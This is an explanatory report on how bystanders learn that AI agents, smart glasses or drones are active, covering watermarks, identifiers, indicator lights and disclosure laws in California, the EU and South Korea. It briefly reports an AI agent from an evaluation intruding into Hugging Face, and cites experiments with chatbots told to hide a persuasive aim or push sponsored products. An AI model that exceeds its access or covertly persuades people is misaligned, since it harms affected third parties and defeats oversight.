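# How bystanders can learn that an AI system is active, and how well the signals resist tampering

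## What bystanders need to know and what a disclosure signal must do

A disclosure signal is anything that lets other people learn that an AI system or a sensor is active. It can be a lamp on a camera, a sentence at the start of a phone call, a label under a picture, a radio broadcast from a drone or a hidden pattern in a text. With an ordinary chatbot, the person who needs the signal is the user, who chose to open the program and has a fair idea of what it is. But AI systems now also film, phone and write to people who made no such choice. A bystander is someone affected by an AI system who neither runs it nor chose to use it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same way, for people who share a space with someone else's AI assistant and never consented to its effects on them.

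Bystanders encounter AI systems in very different situations. A passer-by walks through the view of a stranger's smart glasses, which have a camera in the frame. A shopkeeper answers the phone, and the caller asking about stock is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools (browsing, buying, sending messages) with little human input. A volunteer who maintains a free software library receives a proposed code change and a run of follow-up messages from an account that an agent operates. AI systems have been able to make convincing phone calls for several years. In its response to Scotland's AI strategy, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) pointed to Google Duplex, a voice assistant that made reservations by phone and copied human speech tics closely enough to seem human to the person who answered.

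### What each of them would need to learn

A passer-by mainly needs to know that a system is active, which is enough to let them turn away or object. It doesn't tell them what the system is doing, since glasses that record a street for a holiday video can show the same light as glasses that match faces against a database.

The shopkeeper benefits more from knowing what the system is doing than from knowing that it is an AI. A caller who asks for prices may want to buy something or may be collecting prices for a competitor, and the shopkeeper can't tell which from the words "this is an AI". In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, so the label made no practical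 difference. When the notice also quoted the bot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. The label's lack of effect may not carry over to a shopkeeper who takes the caller for a human, because that shopkeeper would learn something from the label. In the study, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group, including the one that saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

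The maintainer can read every message and see every change without learning who the operator is, the person or organisation that runs the agent and has to answer for it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain why harm can seldom be traced back to the operator. The affected party sees only the actions, the accounts and the network traffic. The company that hosts the underlying model has logs that point to a customer account, but no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's complaint. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation, and the link between the two emerged only when the investigations connected. Hugging Face has a security team and could not identify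 the operator from the traffic, so a volunteer has little chance of doing so.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the same gap from the design side. Effects on third parties were plainly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but this rarely led to a notice, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it. The person who grants an agent permission is often not the person who later needs a remedy.

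EU law divides responsibility between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts 1,901 AI incidents by these roles, needs a separate code for personal use because the EU's AI Act excludes personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer. A tourist wearing smart glasses therefore operates an AI system but is not a deployer under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an AI agent can also affect the recipient of an email it sends, the audience for its social media posts, and a stranger whose account it changes. Identifying and informing all these people is a hard engineering problem.

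### Kinds of signal, and what makes one hard to defeat

A perceptible signal is one that a person can see or hear unaided. The standard example is a camera's indicator light, usually an LED that should shine whenever the camera records. A spoken "I am an automated assistant" also counts. A machine-readable mark is a signal that only software can read. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its 2024 overview of techniques for labelling synthetic content, calling marks that people can perceive overt and marks that need a detector covert. Every such detector makes some errors, and the one that matters most to innocent people is the false alarm, in which the detector reports AI activity where there was none.

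Two kinds of machine-readable mark need a closer definition. A watermark is a statistical pattern that someone places in an AI system's output or choices and that a detector can find. It sits in the words, the pixels or the decisions themselves, unlike metadata, which travels alongside a file and can get lost on the way. (NIST's usage is wider and includes visible logos.)

With a digital signature, the operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software uses the secret key and a message *m* to compute a signature *s*. Anyone can then check *s* against *m* and the public key, and for practical purposes the check passes only if *s* was made with that secret key and *m* has not changed since. A signed request is a web request with such a signature, so the website can tell which operator's key was used to sign it. The check doesn't show whether the operator is honest. A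 missing signature also doesn't show much about who or what sent a request, because plenty of software and nearly all people send unsigned requests.

A signal is tamper-resistant if it is difficult or expensive to remove, disable or fake. It is tamper-evident if interference leaves a detectable trace. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Security Printing and Seals* treats tamper evidence as generally the more realistic goal for things like identity cards. A seal on a cargo container is easy to break, but it is useful because an inspector can see afterwards that it was broken.

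That depends on someone inspecting the device, and bystanders are poorly placed to do so. The chapter describes three levels at which people check banknotes: members of the public and new cashiers, trained staff with modest equipment, and the issuer's own laboratory. Forgeries usually get past the public, who lack training and often don't want to look closely, since a person who spots a bad note has to bear the loss. A bystander is at best comparable to this untrained group. A passer-by who sees a stranger's glasses for two seconds from across the pavement can't make out a scratch or a broken seal on the frame. The chapter advises that features the public has to judge should be obvious, distinct, intelligible and the same everywhere.

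It also matters what happens when the signal breaks. A system fails closed if it then stops working, like a camera that cannot record once its lamp is dead. It fails open if it carries on in a less secure state after the error. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a weakness. According to the entry, the usual motive is to keep the product running and save on support costs, and the result is a false sense of security. For a bystander, a camera that fails open is arguably worse than one that never had a lamp, because people who know the product will take a dark lamp to mean that it is not recording.

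### Five ways a signal can fail

A disclosure signal can fail in five ways: it is never sent, someone removes it, someone fakes it, the bystander does not notice it, or the bystander notices it but does not understand it.

The simplest failure is that the system emits no signal, and better signal design cannot fix this. An operator can choose a product without the signal, or run an agent on private hardware where no company can add one.

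NIST distinguishes robust watermarks, which survive ordinary handling such as compression, cropping or light paraphrase, from secure ones, which withstand deliberate attempts to remove or forge them. A watermark can easily be robust without being secure, so a test that only compresses and crops images is little evidence of how well a watermark resists an adversary.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways to fake an identifier attached to an AI system. An attacker may alter a genuine identifier on its way to the reader, invent one and attribute it to a trusted author, or attach a genuine identifier to a different system. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against invented identifiers. Preventing the use of a genuine identifier on the wrong system requires a technical link between the identifier and each output.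 A fake can also harm people it doesn't deceive. If an agent that sends spam carries someone else's identifier, an innocent user is blamed and may not know how to show that the system was at fault.

The same paper concedes that people may ignore identifiers, as internet users sometimes ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy, or may misread what an identifier contains. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that 61.2 per cent of participants picked a sponsored product when a shopping chatbot had instructions to promote them, against 22.4 per cent with ordinary search placement. Another group got an explicit warning and saw "Sponsored" beside the promoted items throughout, but the study concludes that disclosure of this kind is not enough to make the persuasion clear to shoppers. Noticing a label did not ensure a benefit in the chatbot experiment either, where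 97.8 per cent of the people who saw the AI label recalled it correctly but it hardly changed their response.

Remedies for one failure tend not to fix the others, and some conflict with each other. A cryptographic signature is extremely hard to forge, but a shopkeeper on the telephone can't directly use it. The shopkeeper would hear a spoken disclosure immediately, but any operator can leave it out.

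### Why the operator may prefer silence

The operator controls the device, the agent's instructions and the signing key, and often loses something by disclosing. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports that an early large experiment on AI sales, by Luo and colleagues, found that telling customers they were dealing with an AI cut purchase rates by more than 79 per cent. That figure comes from an older generation of systems and may not hold today. More recent results from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the loss now depends on what the operator discloses. The bare AI label did no harm to the campaign behind the chatbot. Disclosing the intent halved the persuasion, and participants also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stiffer penalties against it. An operator who wants to look transparent without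 losing anything will therefore pick the label. A purpose statement also depends on the operator's honesty, which is why the two researchers want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments, online services and large companies have an interest in identifiers and the means to press for them. A telephone company could demand one before it connects an agent, and a website could slow down traffic that comes without one. Web encryption spread partly through similar pressure, when browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked it. The argument is fairly convincing for services that agents need, but much less so for passers-by, who have nothing to withhold from the person wearing the glasses.

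Some operators also have good reasons not to give their name to everyone they meet. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the link between an agent and a legal identity to a car's licence plate. Anyone can note down the plate, but the driver's identity stays in a registry that authorised bodies consult when something goes wrong. Under this model, the maintainer would have a number to report without needing the operator's address.

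### Where the idea comes from

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law under which designers should make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction, including with another machine. The name refers to Alan Turing, whose test has a computer pass itself off as human, and to the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh admits that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he defends the idea that the public deserves a warning until it has adjusted to a new technology.

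The proposal considers self-driving cars, which might carry special plates or a magenta light, then voice assistants, online poker and machine-written text. Text is a grey area because readers may care much more about who wrote a match report than about who compiled a table of share prices. Walsh also grants that some deception might be welcome, for instance in interactive fiction or, more controversially, in robot companions for the elderly. He answers the objection that 2015 was too early to worry by arguing that people already misjudged the boundary between human and machine, that the period of first adoption is among the most dangerous, and that society could repeal the law later.

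In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a harsher proposal in The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to ban making them or passing them along, as it does with counterfeit money. He based the technical design on a pattern, found on many banknotes, that makes compliant scanners and printers stop. Phones and computers would look for a similar watermark in messages and interrupt the fakes with a warning, and anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties". One weakness of the analogy is that central banks willingly print the pattern on genuine notes, while Dennett's watermark would have to be put on the counterfeits, possibly by the people who want to deceive. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, published three years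 later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated the call for a ban in the United States.

Walsh and Dennett were mostly concerned with machines that pass for people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers everything an agent does. Its agent identifiers indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. A watermark covers text, images or sound, but an identifier would also cover a purchase, a booking or a request to another company's software, where it could be as simple as an extra line in the request. Its designer must decide which actions carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is present. The choice of who can see it matters most to bystanders, because a bank or a telephone company might receive the identifier when the person on the other end of the line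 does not. The scheme also relies on companies that run agents for their customers, and the paper acknowledges that people who run agents themselves can get around it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts establish which operators must disclose, and to whom, but not whether they comply. A protocol specification shows what a reader could verify if all sides followed it. A proof may show that no watermark can survive every attack, but only under the proof's assumptions. In security testing, a successful bypass shows that the device was vulnerable on that date, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas.

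Surveys of deployed systems come closest to measuring how often operators emit a signal. Experiments are the main source of evidence on whether people notice and understand it, although participants who know they are in a study probably pay more attention than a busy shopkeeper would. Case reports show that a failure has happened outside the laboratory and how it unfolded, but not how often such failures happen, because a case is recorded only after somebody finds out that an AI system was involved.

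## What laws on bots and AI agents require

### California's SB 1001

California's SB 1001 took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first American state law against bots that pass for people. It was partly a response to the 2016 election. According to a Senate analysis quoted by ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, Russian agents published more than 131,000 messages on Twitter and reached 126 million Facebook users with inflammatory posts. Lawmakers also worried about bots that made products and services look more popular than they were.

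The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person. An account that its owner mostly runs by hand but occasionally lets an AI agent run is therefore probably not a bot under this law.

California's law makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in the state only if the operator intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The operator must also do this to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Read literally, the law doesn't cover a bot that poses as a human but describes its product accurately. *Siri, Who Are You?* (2018), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that intent is also hard to prove.

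Under SB 1001, an operator who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable, as long as the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Disclosure is therefore a defence against a charge of deception, and the law does not require all bots to identify themselves. Summaries often omit this distinction. For example, the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclosure from any bot that communicates with a Californian.

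The law's prohibition covers every public-facing website or app, however small. Another article in the National Law Review says the law applies only to websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, a second common reading that the text doesn't support. That figure is part of the definition of an "online platform", a term the prohibition doesn't use. The term appears only in an exemption, which frees the service providers of such platforms, including web hosts and internet providers, from any duty under the law.

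Exempting platforms limits the law, because they can often see signs of automation that their users can't. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes an earlier draft that would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly to those reports and send regular figures to the state's Attorney General. The final law includes none of these requirements.

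SB 1001 offers little to the bystanders described earlier. It doesn't cover an agent that sends a volunteer maintainer a code change, because the agent is not selling anything or asking for a vote. The shopkeeper's caller may want to buy something, but the law covers only communication on websites and apps, not ordinary phone calls. An older Californian rule covers some phone calls. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), a business that uses an automatic dialling device must have a live human voice introduce the call, name the business, ask for consent to play the recording and mention it if the recorded voice is artificial. That rule was written for recordings, so it is a poor fit for an agent that holds a conversation.

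SB 1001 has no penalty clause either. ABTL considered it likely that courts would find no right for private people to sue. That would leave enforcement to the Attorney General, who can treat a violation as unfair competition under a different statute. No enforcement action under the law appears to be publicly known, though a warning letter or quiet settlement might not have become public. Operators have therefore had little visible reason to fear the law.

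### Later state laws

Californian lawmakers tried to close most of these gaps in 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required a bot to disclose that it is a bot when it first communicates with a person, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead anyone about its identity. The bill dropped the conditions about intent, sales and votes. It would have covered bots that communicate autonomously and that a reasonable person could take for human, including the agent that writes to the maintainer. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

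AB 410 passed the California Senate's judiciary committee by 13 votes to 0. In *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations then warned that the bill's new penalty might impose significant costs on the courts. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

The laws that did pass are narrower. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a human-like relationship with their users. PPC Land's *California law requires AI to tell you it's AI* explains that disclosure is required if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot human, so nobody has to prove what the operator intended. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) adds that users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees. This remedy is much stronger than anything in SB 1001, but it is for users rather than bystanders.

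California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, bars large private businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as a human (California Legislature, *AB 1609*, 2026). According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Legislation* (2026), the threshold is $500 million in yearly revenue. The business must also disclose the chatbot, let customers ask for a human during business hours, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. The business owes these duties to its customers, and AB 1609 gives no matching right to an employee who answers a call from a customer's AI agent.

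In 2026, California also extended its AI Transparency Act, through SB 1000, to generative AI systems with fewer than a million monthly users. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the law's focus also moves from disclosures that people can see to disclosures embedded in the content. More systems will therefore mark their content, but a person without a detector may learn less from the marks. By contrast, SB 1050 requires a clear and conspicuous notice in advertisements that prominently feature a realistic AI-generated performer.

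Other states differ mainly in when the duty begins. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, as amended in 2025, requires most businesses to disclose AI use only when a consumer clearly asks, but members of licensed professions must disclose it at the start of high-risk conversations. The state can fine businesses and professionals up to $2,500 per violation. Maine's 2025 law on chatbots in commerce requires a notice whenever a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human, even if the consumer doesn't ask, and treats a breach as an unfair trade practice. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to notify users at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

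Utah's rule is the weakest of these for a bystander, because it helps only people who are already suspicious, and a convincing caller doesn't make them so. All three laws also protect consumers or users, and a shopkeeper who answers an agent's call would probably count as neither, being at work and the seller.

Federal law could override these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and California's governor signed the new AI laws nine months after the order.

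### Objections about free speech and anonymity

American courts treat compelled speech as a constitutional problem, much like censorship, so a law that makes a bot say "I am a bot" needs a justification. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, argued in a letter about AB 410 that requiring all bots to disclose themselves, not only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant public interest and violates the First Amendment. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, EFF reasoned that some chatbots only pass on answers that a person wrote in advance, so those answers are that person's speech, and that humans also code the more sophisticated chatbots.

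The committee accepts the point about prewritten answers and disputes the rest. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, it argues that an AI system has no speech rights of its own and that the Constitution applies only where a rule restricts a human's expression. The output of a program that follows fixed rules is the programmer's message, but nobody chose the particular sentences produced by a model that has learned from data. The committee cites a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the link between an output and a human's right to free speech.

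It also argues that a disclosure rule burdens speech less than most restrictions do, because a bot may still talk about anything as long as it discloses that it is a bot. Courts therefore review disclosure rules less strictly and, in one appeals court's words, "routinely" uphold them.

The committee concedes that the answer may differ where someone has tuned a bot closely to their own message, and that deciding which cases qualify will require a detailed look at the facts. This concession is serious because the operator's instructions to the bot, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, are often what the other person most needs to know about. An operator who writes such instructions in detail can fairly plausibly claim the bot's words as their own speech. The free-speech argument is thus weakest against a rule that only requires the disclosure "this is an AI" and stronger against one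 that would make operators reveal their aims.

The anonymity objection to bot disclosure laws concerns people more than bots. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that lawmakers narrowed SB 1001 considerably, seemingly to avoid a constitutional challenge to an earlier version that broadly prohibited anonymity among bots. If the law had required platforms to act on reports of undisclosed bots, they would also have received reports about humans, and people who write under pseudonyms can't easily prove they are human without revealing something about themselves. The final law avoids this problem by placing no duties on platforms. A label that only says an account is a bot doesn't identify its operator, so most of the risk to anonymity comes from how a labelling rule is enforced.

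### What the EU requires of AI agents

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure whether or not the operator meant to deceive. The relevant part, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. On 20 July 2026, the Commission issued its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The full text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. National authorities will probably still follow the guidelines until a court rules otherwise.

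Article 50(1) requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This applies whatever the subject of the conversation, and it covers phone calls, emails and contacts that the AI system starts. The Commission's examples include customer service bots, bots on social networks, humanoid robots and coding agents.

Under paragraph 31, AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet once customers start using it. When they can't, they should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including one who represents a company.

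A shopkeeper in the EU should therefore hear that the caller is an AI and for whom it is calling. A caller that collects prices for a competitor would have to name the competitor, which would largely reveal the purpose of the call. The maintainer would likewise learn on whose behalf the code change was submitted. None of the American laws described above requires this much disclosure.

The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. The Commission summarises Article 50(1) as requiring that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the principal comes from the Commission's interpretation, which it bases on the need for accountability when people delegate tasks. A provider could argue in court that the guidelines add a duty the Act doesn't contain.

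Naming the principal also raises the anonymity problem more sharply than SB 1001 did. For example, someone might want an agent to ask several clinics about a treatment without giving their name. The paragraph provides no exception for such cases and doesn't settle how specific the name must be. A number that only an authority can trace, like the licence plate in Chan and colleagues' comparison, might preserve anonymity while keeping the principal traceable, but it is unclear whether the Commission would accept it.

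Providers can choose how to disclose. Suitable methods include a label at the top of an email that an agent wrote and a spoken statement at the start of a call, but a tone alone is not enough. Paragraph 36 adds credentials that show an agent's AI identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". The Commission has in mind the EU's digital identity wallets, which can hold electronic attestations of who an agent is and what it may do. Such credentials would make identities harder to fake, but the phrase "to the extent feasible" gives providers considerable discretion.

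According to paragraph 38, a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own. Neither is a vague word such as "assistant", a general statement that a website uses AI, or a machine-readable mark that the person can't perceive during the interaction. The Commission insists on a perceptible signal for live conversations.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Under paragraph 40, providers should give reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, and when users are children or elderly people. Providers must also ensure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about this. This duty applies in addition to the initial notice, whereas Utah's rule for ordinary businesses requires disclosure only on request.

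A provider may skip the notice where the AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person, but the Commission wants "almost no doubt left" before anyone relies on this exemption. It gives the example of code review chatbots that only professional developers can use. By contrast, nothing makes the AI obvious to a maintainer who gets messages from an ordinary-looking account. Systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations, such as an undercover AI agent, are also exempt, but an AI hotline where the public reports crimes is not.

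Another limit, which could matter more in practice, is that Article 50(1) does not apply when a person properly reviews an AI-written message and sends it as their own, because the contact with the recipient is then no longer direct. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review is not enough, but the recipient cannot check whether the sender read the message carefully.

### Marks in the output

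Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. Providers must also make a means of detection, with human-readable results, available to people who may come across the content. These people have to start the check themselves. The Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone wants to check content and opens the detector.

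Paragraph 79 sets out four requirements for the technology. A solution must be effective, meaning that it can find the provider's own marks and so help people distinguish that content from other content. It must be reliable under normal conditions and work with other providers' systems. It must also be robust to both common alterations and adversarial attacks, so in NIST's terms a mark must be secure as well as robust.

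Providers must meet this demand only as far as is technically feasible, and they may take into account costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. They need not adopt methods that are still experimental. If nobody can build a watermark for short texts that withstands attack, the law doesn't oblige a provider to have one. Following a voluntary code of practice is a recognised way for providers to show that they comply.

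Several kinds of output need no mark, including source code and its comments. In the maintainer's case, the agent must identify itself in its messages, and longer messages must carry a mark, but the code change can be unmarked. If someone later copies the code into another project, nothing in it has to show where it came from.

Article 50(4) also requires deployers to label deepfakes in a way that people notice. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that deployers can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark for this. Deployers must also label AI-written texts that they publish to tell people about matters of public interest. They can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and someone accepts editorial responsibility for publishing it.

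### Three gaps for bystanders

A system that only collects data does not "interact" with anyone. Under paragraph 30, interaction requires an exchange in both directions, and the Commission gives automated facial-recognition access controls as an example of a system that does not qualify. Someone who walks past a camera gives it information but gets nothing back, so Article 50(1) gives that person no right to a notice, even if an AI system analyses every frame. Someone who talks to the assistant in their smart glasses must be told that it is an AI, even though they already know this. The provision does not require any notice to the people the glasses record. Article 50(2) does not help them either, because it covers content that an AI system generates or manipulates, not plain recordings.

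The second gap concerns what agents do on the web. Under paragraph 63, an action such as a web request or a browser click is not synthetic content and needs no mark if nobody is meant to perceive it directly. Article 50(1) doesn't cover exchanges between machines either. EU law therefore requires no signal when an agent reads a small shop's whole website, compares its prices and fills a basket. The duty starts once the agent writes to the owner. This is a sensible reading of a law about deception, since nobody is there to be deceived, but a website owner may care a great deal about automated visits. Any signal of those visits has to come from technical standards or from pressure by the websites themselves.

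The third gap is the exemption for purely personal, non-professional use, which also covers the tourist with smart glasses. According to paragraph 19, it applies to a private person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The person depicted and the viewers then have no claim to a label under Article 50(4). A paid influencer doesn't qualify for the exemption, because regular economic benefit makes an activity professional.

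Paragraph 20 limits the exemption to the user. The provider's product must still mark its output and identify itself in conversation. If a private person sends a commercial AI agent to haggle over a second-hand bicycle, the agent should disclose that it is an AI because its provider built it to do so. This protection depends on how well the agent is designed. Providers are responsible for the system as they placed it on the market, and a private user who stops the agent from identifying itself breaks no duty under Article 50.

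The law is less clear about someone who assembles an agent at home from free components. Makers of open-source components that are not complete AI systems have no duties under Article 50. But the exemption for private use covers only deployers, and a natural person who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name can be a provider. On a strict reading, the hobbyist would have to make the same disclosures as a company. The guidelines discuss in-house systems only for companies and other organisations. An authority also seems very unlikely to inspect a home computer to check for compliance.

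### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 50(3) is the only part of Article 50 that protects people who merely pass by. It requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform everyone exposed to the systems, even people who do not interact with them. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the European Commission's introductory page on the rules, justifies this requirement on the grounds that these systems increasingly reach people without their knowledge.

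The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, and a biometric categorisation system as one meant to use such data to assign people to categories, such as age or gender. The duty applies whether the analysis is live or done later from a recording, and it extends to children. As an example of a proper notice, the Commission describes a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where a camera sorts visitors by age. The sign must be in place by the time a visitor is exposed to the system, but the deployer may give the information earlier.

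Article 50(3) requires the deployer to tell visitors that the system is running, but not why, although data protection law may require that explanation. Giving notice doesn't make the system lawful. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools even if the deployer posts a sign.

Matching a face against a database to find a name does not fit either definition very well, because it identifies a person and doesn't infer an emotion or assign a category. Glasses that guess a stranger's age seem to come under the transparency rule in Article 50(3) if the wearer uses them professionally. Glasses that look up the stranger's name may not, though many people would find them more intrusive. A tourist who uses either function for fun is exempt. Other parts of EU law do restrict biometric identification.

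Article 50's police exception is also wider for emotion recognition and categorisation than for other uses. The other police exceptions apply only if a law authorises the undisclosed use, while this one applies if the general rules on police powers permit it, with safeguards for other people's rights.

### Fines, complaints and compliance

A company that violates Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and for EU institutions it is 750,000 euros. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also provides the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines.

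Only the duty to mark AI-generated output came with a delay. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* traces the delay to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Older conversational systems and agents had to identify themselves from August. Content from before 2 August needs no mark or label, except for AI-written texts on matters of public interest that someone publishes later.

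Anyone may complain to an authority about a suspected violation, including people whom the system didn't affect. This improves considerably on SB 1001, under which a deceived Californian probably can't sue and must rely on the Attorney General to act. Still, complaints work badly for this type of offence. A shopkeeper who never found out that a caller was an AI has nothing to report, so operators of more convincing agents will face fewer complaints.

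Authorities can also act on their own initiative, which is more promising for commercial products. They can obtain the agent, have it call a number and listen for the disclosure that Article 50 requires. The article doesn't show how many agents now in use would pass this test, and a provider's claim of compliance is weak evidence, because an agent that discloses itself in the provider's tests may stop doing so after a customer rewrites its instructions.

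## Rules that make cameras, drones and self-driving cars signal

Cameras, drones and cars signal through hardware, unlike AI agents, so lawmakers can regulate the manufacturer that fits a lamp or transmitter, the owner who has to keep it working, and anyone who sells a way to bypass it. The EU's AI Act regulates little of this. The existing rules come from privacy, aviation and vehicle law, and they differ in whom they bind.

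### Filming in South Korea and Europe

An amendment added Article 25-2 to South Korea's data protection law in September 2023. The article covers filming with mobile cameras for business purposes in public places. KLRI's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Act*, defines these cameras as devices that take or transmit pictures and can be worn, carried or mounted on something movable. Yulchon's law firm note *PIPC Publishes New Guideline on the Protection and Use of Personal Visual* (2024) gives autonomous vehicles, robots, drones and body cameras as examples. One ground on which a business may film is that it clearly indicated the filming and the people concerned didn't refuse. A person who misses the signal can therefore be counted as not having refused.

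The business must indicate the filming by means such as light, sound or a signboard, according to Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*. The enforcement decree, translated in Prighter's *Indication of Photographing with Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, adds written notices and announcements, and requires that people be able to recognise the filming easily. A delivery robot could comply with a lamp, a spoken message or a sign on its side. The range of options suits machines of very different shapes, but passers-by have no single signal to learn.

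The decree also has an exception for filming methods that make direct notice difficult, such as drone filming. A business may then post the notice on a website that the Korean privacy regulator runs. Someone under the drone would have to know about the website and think to check it.

These duties apply only to those who film for business, so a tourist wearing smart glasses has none. The notice provisions don't require manufacturers to include a lamp or prohibit anyone from disabling one. A company breaks the rule if it switches off its robot's lamp and gives no other notice, but the person who sold it the modification for switching off the lamp does not.

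In September 2021, when Facebook (now Meta) launched its first camera glasses with Ray-Ban, the Irish and Italian data protection authorities questioned whether the recording light was effective. The Irish authority accepted that phones also film strangers, but reasoned that people can usually see the phone, whereas the glasses had only a very small light. Facebook and its partner had not shown the authorities that they had tested the light comprehensively in the field. The Irish authority asked Facebook to demonstrate that the light worked and to run a public information campaign.

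That request put the burden of proof on the maker, but it did not lead to a technical standard. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, mentions a German complaint that the glasses violate privacy law and a rumour that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, is drafting new rules. For now, EU data protection law imposes a general duty to inform people about the collection of their data, but exempts purely personal use. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that a home security camera covering a public street is not exempt. A tourist's glasses might not be exempt either, but the ruling concerned a fixed camera that filmed continuously.

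### American bills on smart glasses

The United States has no national requirement for a recording light, and Android Authority noted in June 2026 that nothing there stops manufacturers from leaving it out of future models. US senators asked Meta in October to explain how it reduces the privacy risks of its glasses, as Dent (2026) reported in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*, but their questions create no legal duty.

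California came close to a much stricter rule with SB 1130. The bill first aimed to shut down the market for technology that disables recording lights. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), the bill's author then added, at the committee's request, a ban on making wearable recording devices without an indicator. Without the ban, a company could have avoided the rule by selling glasses with no light at all.

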